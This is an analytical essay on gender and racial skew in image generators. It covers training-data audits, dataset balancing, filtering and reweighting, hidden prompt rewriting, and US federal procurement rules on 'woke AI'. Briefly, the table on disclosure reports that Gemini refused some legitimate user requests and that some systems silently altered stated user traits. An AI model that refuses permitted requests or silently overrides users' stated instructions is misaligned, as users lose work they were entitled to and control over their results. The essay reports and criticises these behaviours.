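Image models learn entangled traits from the pictures and captions in their training data, so an obvious alternative to patching the model is to correct the data. Smith and colleagues call many current methods temporary patches and say that addressing bias at the root requires curating the data or retraining the model. That would be the better approach if the data caused most of the skew and developers could realistically correct them. There is fairly good evidence that the data cause most of the skew, at least for gender, but the condition that developers can correct them is much harder to meet.

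### The people in LAION-400M

Web datasets rarely label the people in their pictures, so for years researchers could only study small samples. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled nearly all of one public dataset, which pairs about 400 million web images with captions. They worked as follows:

1. A detection program drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million in total. The researchers dropped boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because labels for such small figures are unreliable. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
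2. Three vision-language models labelled samples of these boxes. The researchers mostly kept the cases on which all three agreed, and used them to train one classifier for perceived gender and another for perceived race or ethnicity.
3. The two classifiers then labelled all 199.9 million boxes, with "unclear" as a possible answer.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The classifier labelled the people in about 28% of the boxes as White and in about 7% as Black, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so White people appear in well over half of those that do. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people each account for a small share.

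The captions also differ between groups. Girrbach and colleagues searched them for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those pictures with the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in share among pictures with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

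A rise of 206% means that Middle Eastern people appear about three times as often as expected from their overall share. The search is crude because its word list includes terms such as "battery" and "poaching", which often have nothing to do with crime. A caption with the word "homicide" may also accompany a picture of a detective or a victim. But a separate measure gave a similar result. Among captions that software rated as positive or negative, 40% of those for Middle Eastern people were negative, the highest figure for any racial group. The figure was 33% for men and 21% for women.

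### How much of the skew comes from the data

Girrbach and colleagues compared the dataset with the models using 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the LAION-400M pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share of women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion and calculated the share again.

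A straight line relating the two shares accounted for 63–64% of the variation between words (*R*²). For one CLIP model, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which pictures the researchers used to measure its bias. They summarise these results by saying that how often words and genders appear together predicts 60–70% of gender bias. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

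An *R*² of 0.64 describes how closely a straight line fits the relationship between the data and the model's output, not what share of the bias the data caused. Suppose a model drew 10% women where the data had 40%, 50% where the data had 50%, and 90% where the data had 60%. A straight line would fit these points perfectly, giving an *R*² of 1, even though the model greatly exaggerated every imbalance.

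The correlation also can't establish what caused the skew. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of a larger dataset, LAION-5B, so LAION-400M is only a stand-in for its real training data. The model's text encoder learned from another collection, which probably contains similar associations, so the correlation could look the same even if the encoder produced much of the skew. To test the cause, researchers would need to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results.

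Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model trained to match its data would exaggerate the data's imbalances at all. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of 62 occupations with LAION pictures whose captions named the same occupations. With *G* for the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* for the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

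*A* = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

The engineer example that Smith and colleagues' survey cites as a case of amplification comes from this study. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so *A* is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But when Seshadri and colleagues counted only training pictures whose captions didn't state a gender, women made up about 10% of those too, and the apparent amplification disappeared. The survey leaves out this correction.

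Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as with "female doctor". For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated it, compared with 30% of those for men. If women made up 25% of all the mechanics, their share of the pictures with no stated gender would be

(0.25 × 0.32) / (0.25 × 0.32 + 0.75 × 0.70) ≈ 13%

A model that learned these captions perfectly would therefore draw women about 13% of the time when prompted with "a mechanic". An auditor who compared this with the full 25% would conclude that the model had exaggerated the imbalance.

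Across all the occupations, the measured amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Captions used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions with no stated gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

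The last figure understates amplification because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. Some exaggeration remains, but mismatched wording explains much of the apparent amplification. It may also explain part of Friedrich and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the gender skew for 56% of occupations, since they chose their training pictures by similarity to the prompt rather than by caption.

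Suppose a developer collected enough pictures to make half the mechanics women but kept the same captioning habits. Women would still make up only 31% of the pictures with no stated gender, so the model would still draw mostly men for "a mechanic". The developer would have to balance the pictures with no stated gender or rewrite the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

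Generation settings unrelated to the training data can also change the demographic mix. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept Stable Diffusion 2.1's weights fixed and varied the number of denoising steps for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps, so women went from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. The skew kept growing after image quality stopped improving. Changing the number of steps couldn't remove the bias, since even the best result was about 95% men, but the experiment shows that the dataset alone doesn't determine how skewed the images are.

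### Labels, counts and combinations

Before balancing a dataset by race, a developer has to label the people in it. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two people agreed and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for perceived race was 0.654, which would mean agreeing on about 70% of the pictures if both people had used eight labels (seven groups and "unclear") equally often. They often disagreed about whether a person was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about whether a person was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

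The classifier's agreement with the two people averaged 0.638, almost as high as their agreement with each other, so a better classifier could score only slightly higher by this standard. The problem is that people disagree on the right answer, and nobody asked the people in the pictures how they identify.

Labelling errors distort the data most for small groups. If the classifier mislabelled 2% of the White people in the dataset as Latino, it would add about 1.1 million people to a group that makes up only a small part of the data. A developer could then believe Latino people were well represented when many of the pictures labelled Latino showed White people.

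Suppose the labels were perfect and the developer only wanted equal numbers of White and Black people. The simplest method is to delete pictures of the larger group:

(0.28 − 0.07) × 199.9 million ≈ 42 million

Deleting pictures until there are as many boxes labelled Black as White would remove 42 million White boxes, three quarters of them all. The developer would lose those examples of clothes, poses and places without gaining any new pictures of Black people. Deleting a picture also removes everyone else in it, and the images with people contain 1.9 labelled boxes on average. Balancing the smaller groups as well would remove far more. If the smallest group made up 1% of the boxes, equal numbers for all seven groups would leave 14 million people with a race label, out of somewhat under 100 million.

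The developer could instead repeat pictures of the smaller groups. Each Black person would have to count four times to match the White total, and each member of a group with a 1% share would have to count 28 times. But a model may copy pictures that are repeated in its training data. When OpenAI investigated why its early models sometimes reproduced training images, it found that the copied images all had many near-duplicates in the data. Almost all the copied images were simple graphics, so photographs of people may be less at risk. Even so, a model that sees the same few faces repeatedly learns less variety than one that sees new faces.

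Balancing each group overall also leaves imbalances within occupations and other roles. Two genders and seven racial groups make 14 combinations, and with 2,261 words for kinds of people there are

14 × 2,261 = 31,654 cells

People are spread very unevenly across the cells. If all 199.9 million had a race label and were spread evenly, each cell would have more than 6,000. But Girrbach and colleagues kept any word that appeared at least 100 times, and 100 pictures of single people that matched the dataset's average would include about seven Black people, perhaps three of them women. A group with a 1% share would have only one person, so either the men's cell or the women's cell would be empty. Reweighting cannot fill an empty cell. Adding three age groups would raise the number of cells to almost 95,000.

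### Equal numbers, unequal associations

Equal numbers can even make some prompts more biased. In LAION-400M, White people outnumber Black people by about four to one, but Black people's share rises by 51% among pictures with crime words, while White people's share falls by 22%. Of the Black and White people in those pictures, the proportion who are Black is therefore about

1.51 / (1.51 + 4 × 0.78) ≈ 33%

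Now suppose a developer deletes White people at random until the two groups are equal. Random deletion doesn't change how often crime words appear with each group, so the proportion becomes

1.51 / (1.51 + 0.78) ≈ 66%

A model trained on the new data would draw more Black people for "a person", as intended. It would also tend to draw more Black people for "a criminal", because the developer had removed many of the pictures that linked crime words with White people. To avoid this, the developer would also have to balance the people within the crime-related pictures.

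Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested both kinds of balancing. They trained more than 150 models of the CLIP type and distinguished representation bias (unequal numbers) from association bias (a link between a group and something else, such as a job). Their method gives each training example a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is used as its chance of staying in the dataset. With *s* = 1 if the example shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, *y* = 1 if it involves a particular occupation, and π as the target share of women, the weights have to satisfy two conditions as closely as possible:

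average of *q*(*s* − π) ≈ 0

average of *q*(*s* − π)*y* ≈ 0

The first condition makes women's share of the whole dataset match the target. The second does the same within each occupation on the list.

It met these conditions while keeping about 90% of the data, so balancing doesn't always require discarding a large share of the data. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced only perceived gender, which has two groups of fairly similar size. Race has more groups, which differ much more in size, and its labels are less reliable.

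Balancing reduced both kinds of bias without removing either. In the largest test, the researchers showed a model one picture of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given job. They measured the gap between how often it chose each gender, and reported the gap for the most skewed occupation:

| Test pictures | Ordinary data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
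| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

Training on balanced data from the start reduced the model's gender bias on FairFace only modestly, with the share of times it chose one gender falling from 69% to 65%. Its accuracy at recognising objects rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and it got slightly better at matching captions to pictures. In the earlier tests, which used less carefully filtered data, balancing had made that matching worse.

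Bias can survive partly because a model can learn the same association indirectly. Even if pilots are balanced by gender, the model may still associate them with men because cockpits look like machinery, which may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to break such links by also balancing gender across related items, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias more than simple balancing did, but association bias was worse, probably because the method couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

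The paper concludes that balancing data helps but isn't enough, and recommends combining it with other methods. Its experiments didn't include image generators. Many generators use a text encoder of this type, so a less biased encoder might lead to less biased pictures. But a generator could also relearn the association from its own training images.

### Cleaning that adds bias

Most large datasets have gone through several filters before anyone counts the people in them. A common filter uses CLIP to measure how well each caption matches its picture and discards pairs that match too poorly. LAION-400M's creators used this filter, so Girrbach and colleagues' counts cover only the pairs that passed it.

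*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) audited the same kind of filter on DataComp's CommonPool, a research collection of 12.8 billion image–caption pairs. The standard threshold keeps the top 30% of pairs. The filter discarded data about LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and favoured data related to Western countries. Some of the groups whose data it discarded most often were already under-represented, a pattern the researchers call exclusion amplification.

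Filtering training images by how attractive they look can introduce bias. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images chosen by the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how good a picture looks. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that the predictor favoured pictures whose captions mention women and tended to remove those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Among the captions of the roughly 625,000 top-rated images, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", nine contained "transgender" and none contained "non-binary". The predictor learned from scores given mainly by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

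OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2's training data worsened a bias against women. The company set the filters strictly so they would catch nearly all violent and sexual images. They removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

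OpenAI suggests this may have happened because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and because the filters themselves were biased. A count of caption words supported the finding, as filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, "woman" would have gone from 50% of the mentions to about 48%. The change for "a ceo" was much larger, so the losses may have been concentrated in certain kinds of pictures. However, the two changes are hard to compare because OpenAI didn't publish the number of CEO images.

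### Reweighting to undo a filter

OpenAI corrected the imbalance left by filtering by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats. Doubling the training loss for each dog picture has the same effect as showing every dog twice, which restores the balance.

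For the real dataset, OpenAI didn't have to decide which groups to adjust. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, using equal numbers of each, and turned the answer into a weight:

*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Pictures that resemble what the filter removed therefore count for more. OpenAI used a simple classifier because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter affected.

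After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and the resulting model behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the prompts where bias had increased.

OpenAI's reweighting of its filtered dataset is the closest published case to an image generator trained on rebalanced data. OpenAI could use the unfiltered dataset as its target, but nobody has a web-sized dataset with a fair mix of people, so a developer who wanted to correct the original bias would have to choose a target and label the people in the pictures. Reweighting can make the remaining pictures of women count for more, but it can't bring back the pictures that the filter removed.

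For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. According to OpenAI, this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The system card doesn't give a figure for the improvement. It describes DALL-E 3's default images as leaning female, while OpenAI's 2025 tests found mostly men. The two results came from different prompts, so they don't show whether the looser filters went too far or not far enough.

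Looser data filters can also make later safeguards more necessary. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, especially of women, and OpenAI added a classifier to steer the model away from them. The DALL-E 3 system card doesn't say whether the looser filters contributed to this, but a developer who keeps more borderline pictures of women in the data has to consider the possibility.

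### Why a finished model can't give data back

All of these corrections work best before training. Once a model is finished, deleting pictures from its dataset has no effect on it, because the model doesn't consult the dataset when it draws. What it learned is in its weights, and each training step changes them slightly:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇*L*(*x*ₜ, θₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights at step *t*, *x*ₜ the pictures used in that step, *L* the training loss and η the step size. How a picture changes the weights depends on their current values, which depend on every earlier picture, and the change then affects every later step. To remove one picture's effect exactly, a developer would have to work out how all the later steps would have gone without it, which in practice means training again.

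A model also learns many things at once from the same picture. A model trained on a photograph of a male surgeon learns what scrubs, gloves and operating lights look like, but it also learns to link "surgeon" with men. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its strict filters on DALL-E 2's training data, saying that a developer can add data to a model later but that making the model forget is much harder.

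Further training on balanced data can change a finished model, but it works better for some biases than for others. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched between ordinary and balanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if it was used for only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning could therefore correct a model's general bias towards men but leave much of its association between men and particular jobs.

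The same experiments show that later training can undo a correction to representation bias. When CLIP models were trained on balanced data first, a final period of training on ordinary data brought much of the bias back. Image generators learn differently from CLIP models, so the size of these effects may not be the same.

Retraining from scratch avoids these problems, but Smith and colleagues say it often takes too much computing power to be practical. They add that curating the data may make a model worse at handling unfamiliar requests.

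Even a developer who could afford to retrain the image network might keep the old text encoder. Developers often use a pretrained encoder and keep its weights fixed while training the rest of the model. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, whose training data OpenAI hasn't released, so nobody outside the company can rebalance that data. For the same reason, Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate the encoder's contribution to the bias from that of the image data. Replacing the encoder would mean retraining the image network to work with the new one.

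The original pictures may also be gone. LAION distributes links instead of images, and by September 2022 about 9% of the image-text pairs in LAION-400M were no longer available. LAION withdrew the successor dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Developers of newer models often say little about their data. Taylor and colleagues quote the description of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which lists only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

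### Generated images in the next training set

Images made by other models can also enter a dataset by accident when people post them online. If those images are more skewed than real photographs, each new model could learn from a more skewed web than the last.

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested one round of this process in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new picture for each caption in a set of about 2.8 million captioned web pictures. They then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the original pictures with the generated ones, and trained a CLIP-type model on each version.

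Bias didn't rise consistently. As the share of generated pictures grew, the model's performance at finding the right picture for a caption became more equal between men and women but less equal between age groups. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same in one test, and half the results showed no clear trend. In a separate experiment with two models that write captions, a measure of skin-tone bias rose from 1.1 to 3.1 in one model and started and ended at 2.2 in the other.

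Chen, Hirota and colleagues suggest that replacing real pictures with generated ones may not have made much difference because the real ones were already heavily skewed. In one sample of the original web pictures, 3,166 showed lighter-skinned people and 318 showed darker-skinned people. They also suggest that because Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to blur faces in pictures of several people, models trained on those pictures may have found it harder to learn about gender or age. Newer generators draw faces much better, so that accidental benefit has probably shrunk.

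These experiments covered a single round, used far less data than commercial models and didn't train any new image generators. They are a reason to doubt that feedback always increases bias, but they can't show what happens over several generations of models.

Suppose 70% of real pictures of doctors show men, and each new training set is half real pictures and half generated ones. If every model reproduced its data exactly, the share would stay at 70%. If every model squared the odds, as in the idealised case of strong guidance, 84% of the first model's pictures would show men, and the share in the next training set would be 77%. It would then rise to about 81% and 82% in later training sets, levelling off near 83%. The real pictures limit the skew, and with only generated pictures the share would approach 100%.

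Patches to an image generator would also affect later training data. If the generated half came from a product that drew equal numbers of men and women, the next training set would contain 60% men instead of 70%. But the product's mistakes could enter the data too. If someone posted a picture of an Asian woman in a Nazi-era uniform with the caption "a German soldier from 1943", a standard caption filter would score it as a good match.

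## Who decides, and whether the user is told

Training data are hard to correct, so developers who want a different mix of people usually have to impose it later, and they choose the target themselves. OpenAI has had at least three targets. It chose the world's population for DALL-E 2 in 2022, and ChatGPT's instructions reportedly called for equal probabilities across groups in late 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI said it eventually wanted underspecified prompts to produce images suited to each user's location, and warned that its choices might not match the demographic make-up of any particular region.

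Disputes over these decisions often treat three separate questions as one: whether the system changes the request, whether the user learns of the change, and whether the user can overrule it. A product can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a system might silently change "a doctor" to "a South Asian doctor" but draw a white doctor whenever someone asks for one, which leaves the user uninformed but still in control. Another system could show every rewritten prompt but ignore the user's corrections.

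### Disclosure and control in real products

Users could avoid DALL-E 2's hidden words by naming both race and gender, though OpenAI's announcement hadn't revealed the words. *ChatGPT image bias*, a post on the technology blog Popular AI (2026), recounts a July 2022 complaint from a user making storyboards whose characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. The user planned to build ethnicity and gender into a prompt-writing tool, which would have restored control but required extra work.

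OpenAI's current interface for software developers is more open. It automatically rewrites image prompts but returns the new text in a field called revised_prompt. People using a developer's app see that text only if the app displays it.

Seeing the rewritten prompt helps users even when they can't prevent the rewriting. In January 2024, a developer who used DALL-E 3 through this kind of interface asked for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer could quote the added words in a complaint and ask whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. At the time, instructing the interface to leave prompts alone greatly reduced the rewriting but didn't stop it, according to *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues,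 2024).

The revised_prompt field also can't reveal a fix made to the model itself. If a developer has fine-tuned the image model to vary the demographics of the doctors it draws, the field can still show only "a doctor".

OpenAI's policy is that the model should follow any traits the user states. Its March 2025 system card also refers users to ChatGPT's personalisation settings, but doesn't report how often the model complies with stated traits. A model can fail to follow the user's words even when the product passes them on accurately. Qwen-Image, for example, followed only about half of the requests that contradicted a stereotype.

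Adobe describes Firefly's regional approach in general terms, but users have had trouble overriding it. In September 2025, a user complained that Firefly mixed ethnic groups in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. A community expert had seen similar results and suggested describing ethnicity in more detail. One complaint is not enough to establish how common the problem is, but it matches the earlier test in which Firefly mostly ignored a request for an old white man.

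| System | Does it change the request or the result? | Does the user learn of it? | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Yes, by adding words | From a general announcement that left out the words | Yes, by naming race and gender |
| OpenAI's developer interface | Yes, by rewriting the prompt | The developer can; the app's users may not | By naming traits; a request not to rewrite only partly worked in 2023 |
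| 4o image generation (2025) | OpenAI aims for a varied default | From general statements in the system card | Yes, according to OpenAI, which gives no success rate |
| Gemini (February 2024) | Yes, by a method Google hasn't fully explained | Google explained it only after the failure | Not reliably, since it refused some requests |
| Adobe Firefly | Yes, according to the user's region | From a general description by Adobe | Not reliably |
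| Nizam and Davis's research system | Yes, to meet a target the user can set | Yes, from saved prompts and sources | Yes, by changing the target |

### What hidden rewriting cost in one experiment

Jahani and colleagues wanted to know how much of the benefit of a better image model comes from users learning to write better prompts for it. Their main experiment, in December 2023, also tested what happens when a language model rewrites those prompts without telling anyone:

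1. Software assigned each participant at random to DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with most rewriting suppressed, or to DALL-E 3 with its normal rewriting by GPT-4. Participants didn't know that the system might change their prompts.
2. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as an architectural photograph or a piece of graphic design. They had 25 minutes and at least ten prompts to copy it as closely as possible, and the best fifth earned a bonus.
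3. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to score how similar they were to the target.

The final sample was 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. (An earlier version of the paper, *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, had 1,891 people.) Without the normal rewriting, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2. With it, the advantage was 0.0069, so rewriting removed

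1 − 0.0069 / 0.0164 ≈ 58%

of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The whole benefit was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, so the loss was about 0.11.

GPT-4 often added details to prompts or changed their wording in ways that didn't help participants copy the target image. It may also have made trial and error less useful, because someone who changes a word to see what happens learns less if GPT-4 changes other words at the same time. This matters because about half of DALL-E 3's advantage came from participants adapting their prompts to it, for example by writing 24% more words.

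This experiment doesn't measure the effect of diversity instructions, because the task was to copy a picture and the rewriting was general. GPT-4 may have been adding ancestries to some prompts that month, as the pizza complaint suggests, but Jahani and colleagues didn't separate those additions from GPT-4's other changes. No group could read the rewritten prompts, so the results don't show whether disclosure would have reduced the loss.

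The latest revision of the paper adds a second experiment, from mid-2025, in which 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs, such as one for a Vermont brewery's logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model picked the better logo in each pair because human raters disagreed too much to provide a stable standard. Rewriting increased DALL-E 3's advantage by 3.2%, with an interval from −5.6% to 12.1%, which is compatible with no effect. Hidden rewriting therefore did measurable harm only when people had an exact picture in mind, not when they were open to suggestions. Hidden demographic changes may likewise matter most to users who already know whom they want to show.

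### Arguments for silent correction

The main argument for correcting images without asking is that most people never change a default. If so, an optional correction would barely alter the pictures that circulate. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, 86% of the individuals DALL-E 3 drew were men. If one user in ten switched on a setting that produced equal shares, and everyone made the same number of pictures, the share of men would still be

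0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 50% = 82.4%

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but the result would be similar for any small share of users.

This is a good argument for having the correction on by default, but not for hiding it. A developer could apply it to everyone, publish the instruction and let users turn it off. If few people change defaults, few would turn it off. Hiding the correction makes a large difference only if many users would turn it off once they knew about it, and then the developer would be imposing it on people who object.

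Notices also have practical drawbacks. A message on every picture would be a nuisance, and one that appeared only when the system added "Black" or "woman" would present those people as exceptions and white men as normal. Making the full rewritten prompt available for every picture would avoid both problems, as long as it stated race and gender for white men as it did for everyone else.

### Arguments for disclosure and user control

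One objection to hidden edits is that they deceive users. Someone who types "a doctor" may assume that the image shows how the model depicts doctors by default, or that it was generated from exactly those words. Defenders can reply that every image generator fills in what the prompt leaves out, as OpenAI notes in its 2025 card, and that users don't expect to be told about added details such as the colour of a cat's scarf.

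That reply is reasonable for traits the user left open, though many users care more about who is in a picture than about a scarf. It fails when the system changes a trait the user stated, because the picture then contradicts an instruction. The charge of deception also applies to uncorrected models, since a user who asks for a doctor and gets a man doesn't know that the model draws doctors as men nine times out of ten. To be open, a developer would therefore have to publish the model's measured skew as well as any correction.

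The other main objection to hiding a fix is that its errors are hard to notice and diagnose. Someone who sees one picture of a female surgeon can't tell whether the model produced a woman by chance or because of a patch. Anyone who read a rewritten prompt for "a German soldier in 1943" that began with "an Asian woman" would know what had gone wrong, but outsiders could only guess at the cause of Gemini's errors.

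Most users probably wouldn't read rewritten prompts, but even a few who do can report faults. For a patch to the model itself, published test results are a better form of disclosure.

One risk of giving users control is that an employer could ask for recruitment pictures that show only white staff. Under OpenAI's stated policy, the employer can already do this by naming the trait in the prompt, so a separate setting would only make such requests easier. A developer worried about them would need rules about how the pictures are used.

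### What developers publish about skew

OpenAI's March 2025 card reported the skew OpenAI had measured and named entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as its key measures of progress on gender.

The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) report neither figure and contain no other demographic evaluation. Their tests concern images that break OpenAI's policies, so a model that drew every doctor as a white man could still do well on them. OpenAI reports in the September card that the main new model showed the user a forbidden image for 1.09% of prompts designed to produce one, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor.

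Without the missing figures, readers can't check whether the 79% share of men in the 2025 results has changed. Outside auditors can test the new models, but their prompts and classifiers differ from OpenAI's, so their results wouldn't be directly comparable with the earlier figures. Neither card gives a reason for leaving the figures out, and their absence doesn't show that OpenAI stopped measuring skew or that the skew got worse.

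When Google explained the Gemini failure, it described what it had intended but gave no error rate, so readers could not tell how often the system departed from that intention.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government took a position on these patches on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order cites a major model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. It doesn't name the model, but the examples match Gemini's.

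The order attributes those pictures to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. This goes further than the public evidence, since Google described the historical errors as an oversight in its tuning. The order also describes DEI as including "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, that could cover a patch that brought the demographics of generated doctors closer to those of real doctors.

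Agency heads may buy only large language models developed in line with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

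The order binds federal agencies and applies to companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI works in the private market. These contracts must require the vendor to pay decommissioning costs if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

Although the order's opening example concerns pictures, its main requirement covers large language models, which it defines as models that generate natural-language responses. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a stand-alone image generator, though it appears to cover a language model that rewrites the generator's prompts. Under the order, later guidance would specify when agencies should apply the principles to other kinds of AI.

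Vendors can meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A published diversity instruction might therefore be acceptable where a hidden one isn't, and a demographic mix that the user requested would have a stronger case. But the order's ban on manipulating responses in favour of DEI has no stated exception for disclosure, so it's unclear whether publishing the instruction is enough.

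The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects that the order pressures companies to adopt the administration's own ideology and targets efforts to reduce racial and gender bias. The order's definition of DEI gives some support to the second objection, since it doesn't distinguish between a patch that falsifies history and one that corrects a model's tendency to exaggerate demographic imbalances.

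### From the order to federal contracts

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued the purchasing guidance on December 11, 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures and create a way for staff to report outputs that break the principles. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow the guidance for those systems too. It expires after two years unless the director extends it.

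At a minimum, federal agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. They can ask for more when the planned use calls for it, including system prompts, the results of bias evaluations and any changes a reseller has made. An agency could therefore request demographic results that a company's public system card leaves out.

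For image tools, the memo only requires agencies to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documents to request. Neither the order nor the memo sets a target distribution for pictures or a test of their historical accuracy.

The memo is milder in tone than the order. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compares it to how the government would treat high-risk contracts in general. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. That is a fair concern for bias evaluations, since a vendor that chooses its own prompts and classifier can strongly influence the result.

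The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a standard contract clause. The March draft named DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that the government could treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideological content, even though some state laws increasingly require such tests. According to another firm, Jenner & Block, the June draft removed the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter. It would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, not just make commercial efforts to comply. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft.

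GSA issued a much reduced version around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking. Agencies could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that most of the wording about "unbiased AI principles" is gone. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The government can still request documents and testing methods tied to the principles, and it reserves the right to check language models for "unsolicited ideological content".

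Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts and told Will that they reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the shorter clause left less room for political misuse but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of EFF supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her objection applies to image generators because one official could call a racially and gender-mixed set of doctors ideological if the user hadn't requested the mix, while another could say the same of a set that showed only white men.

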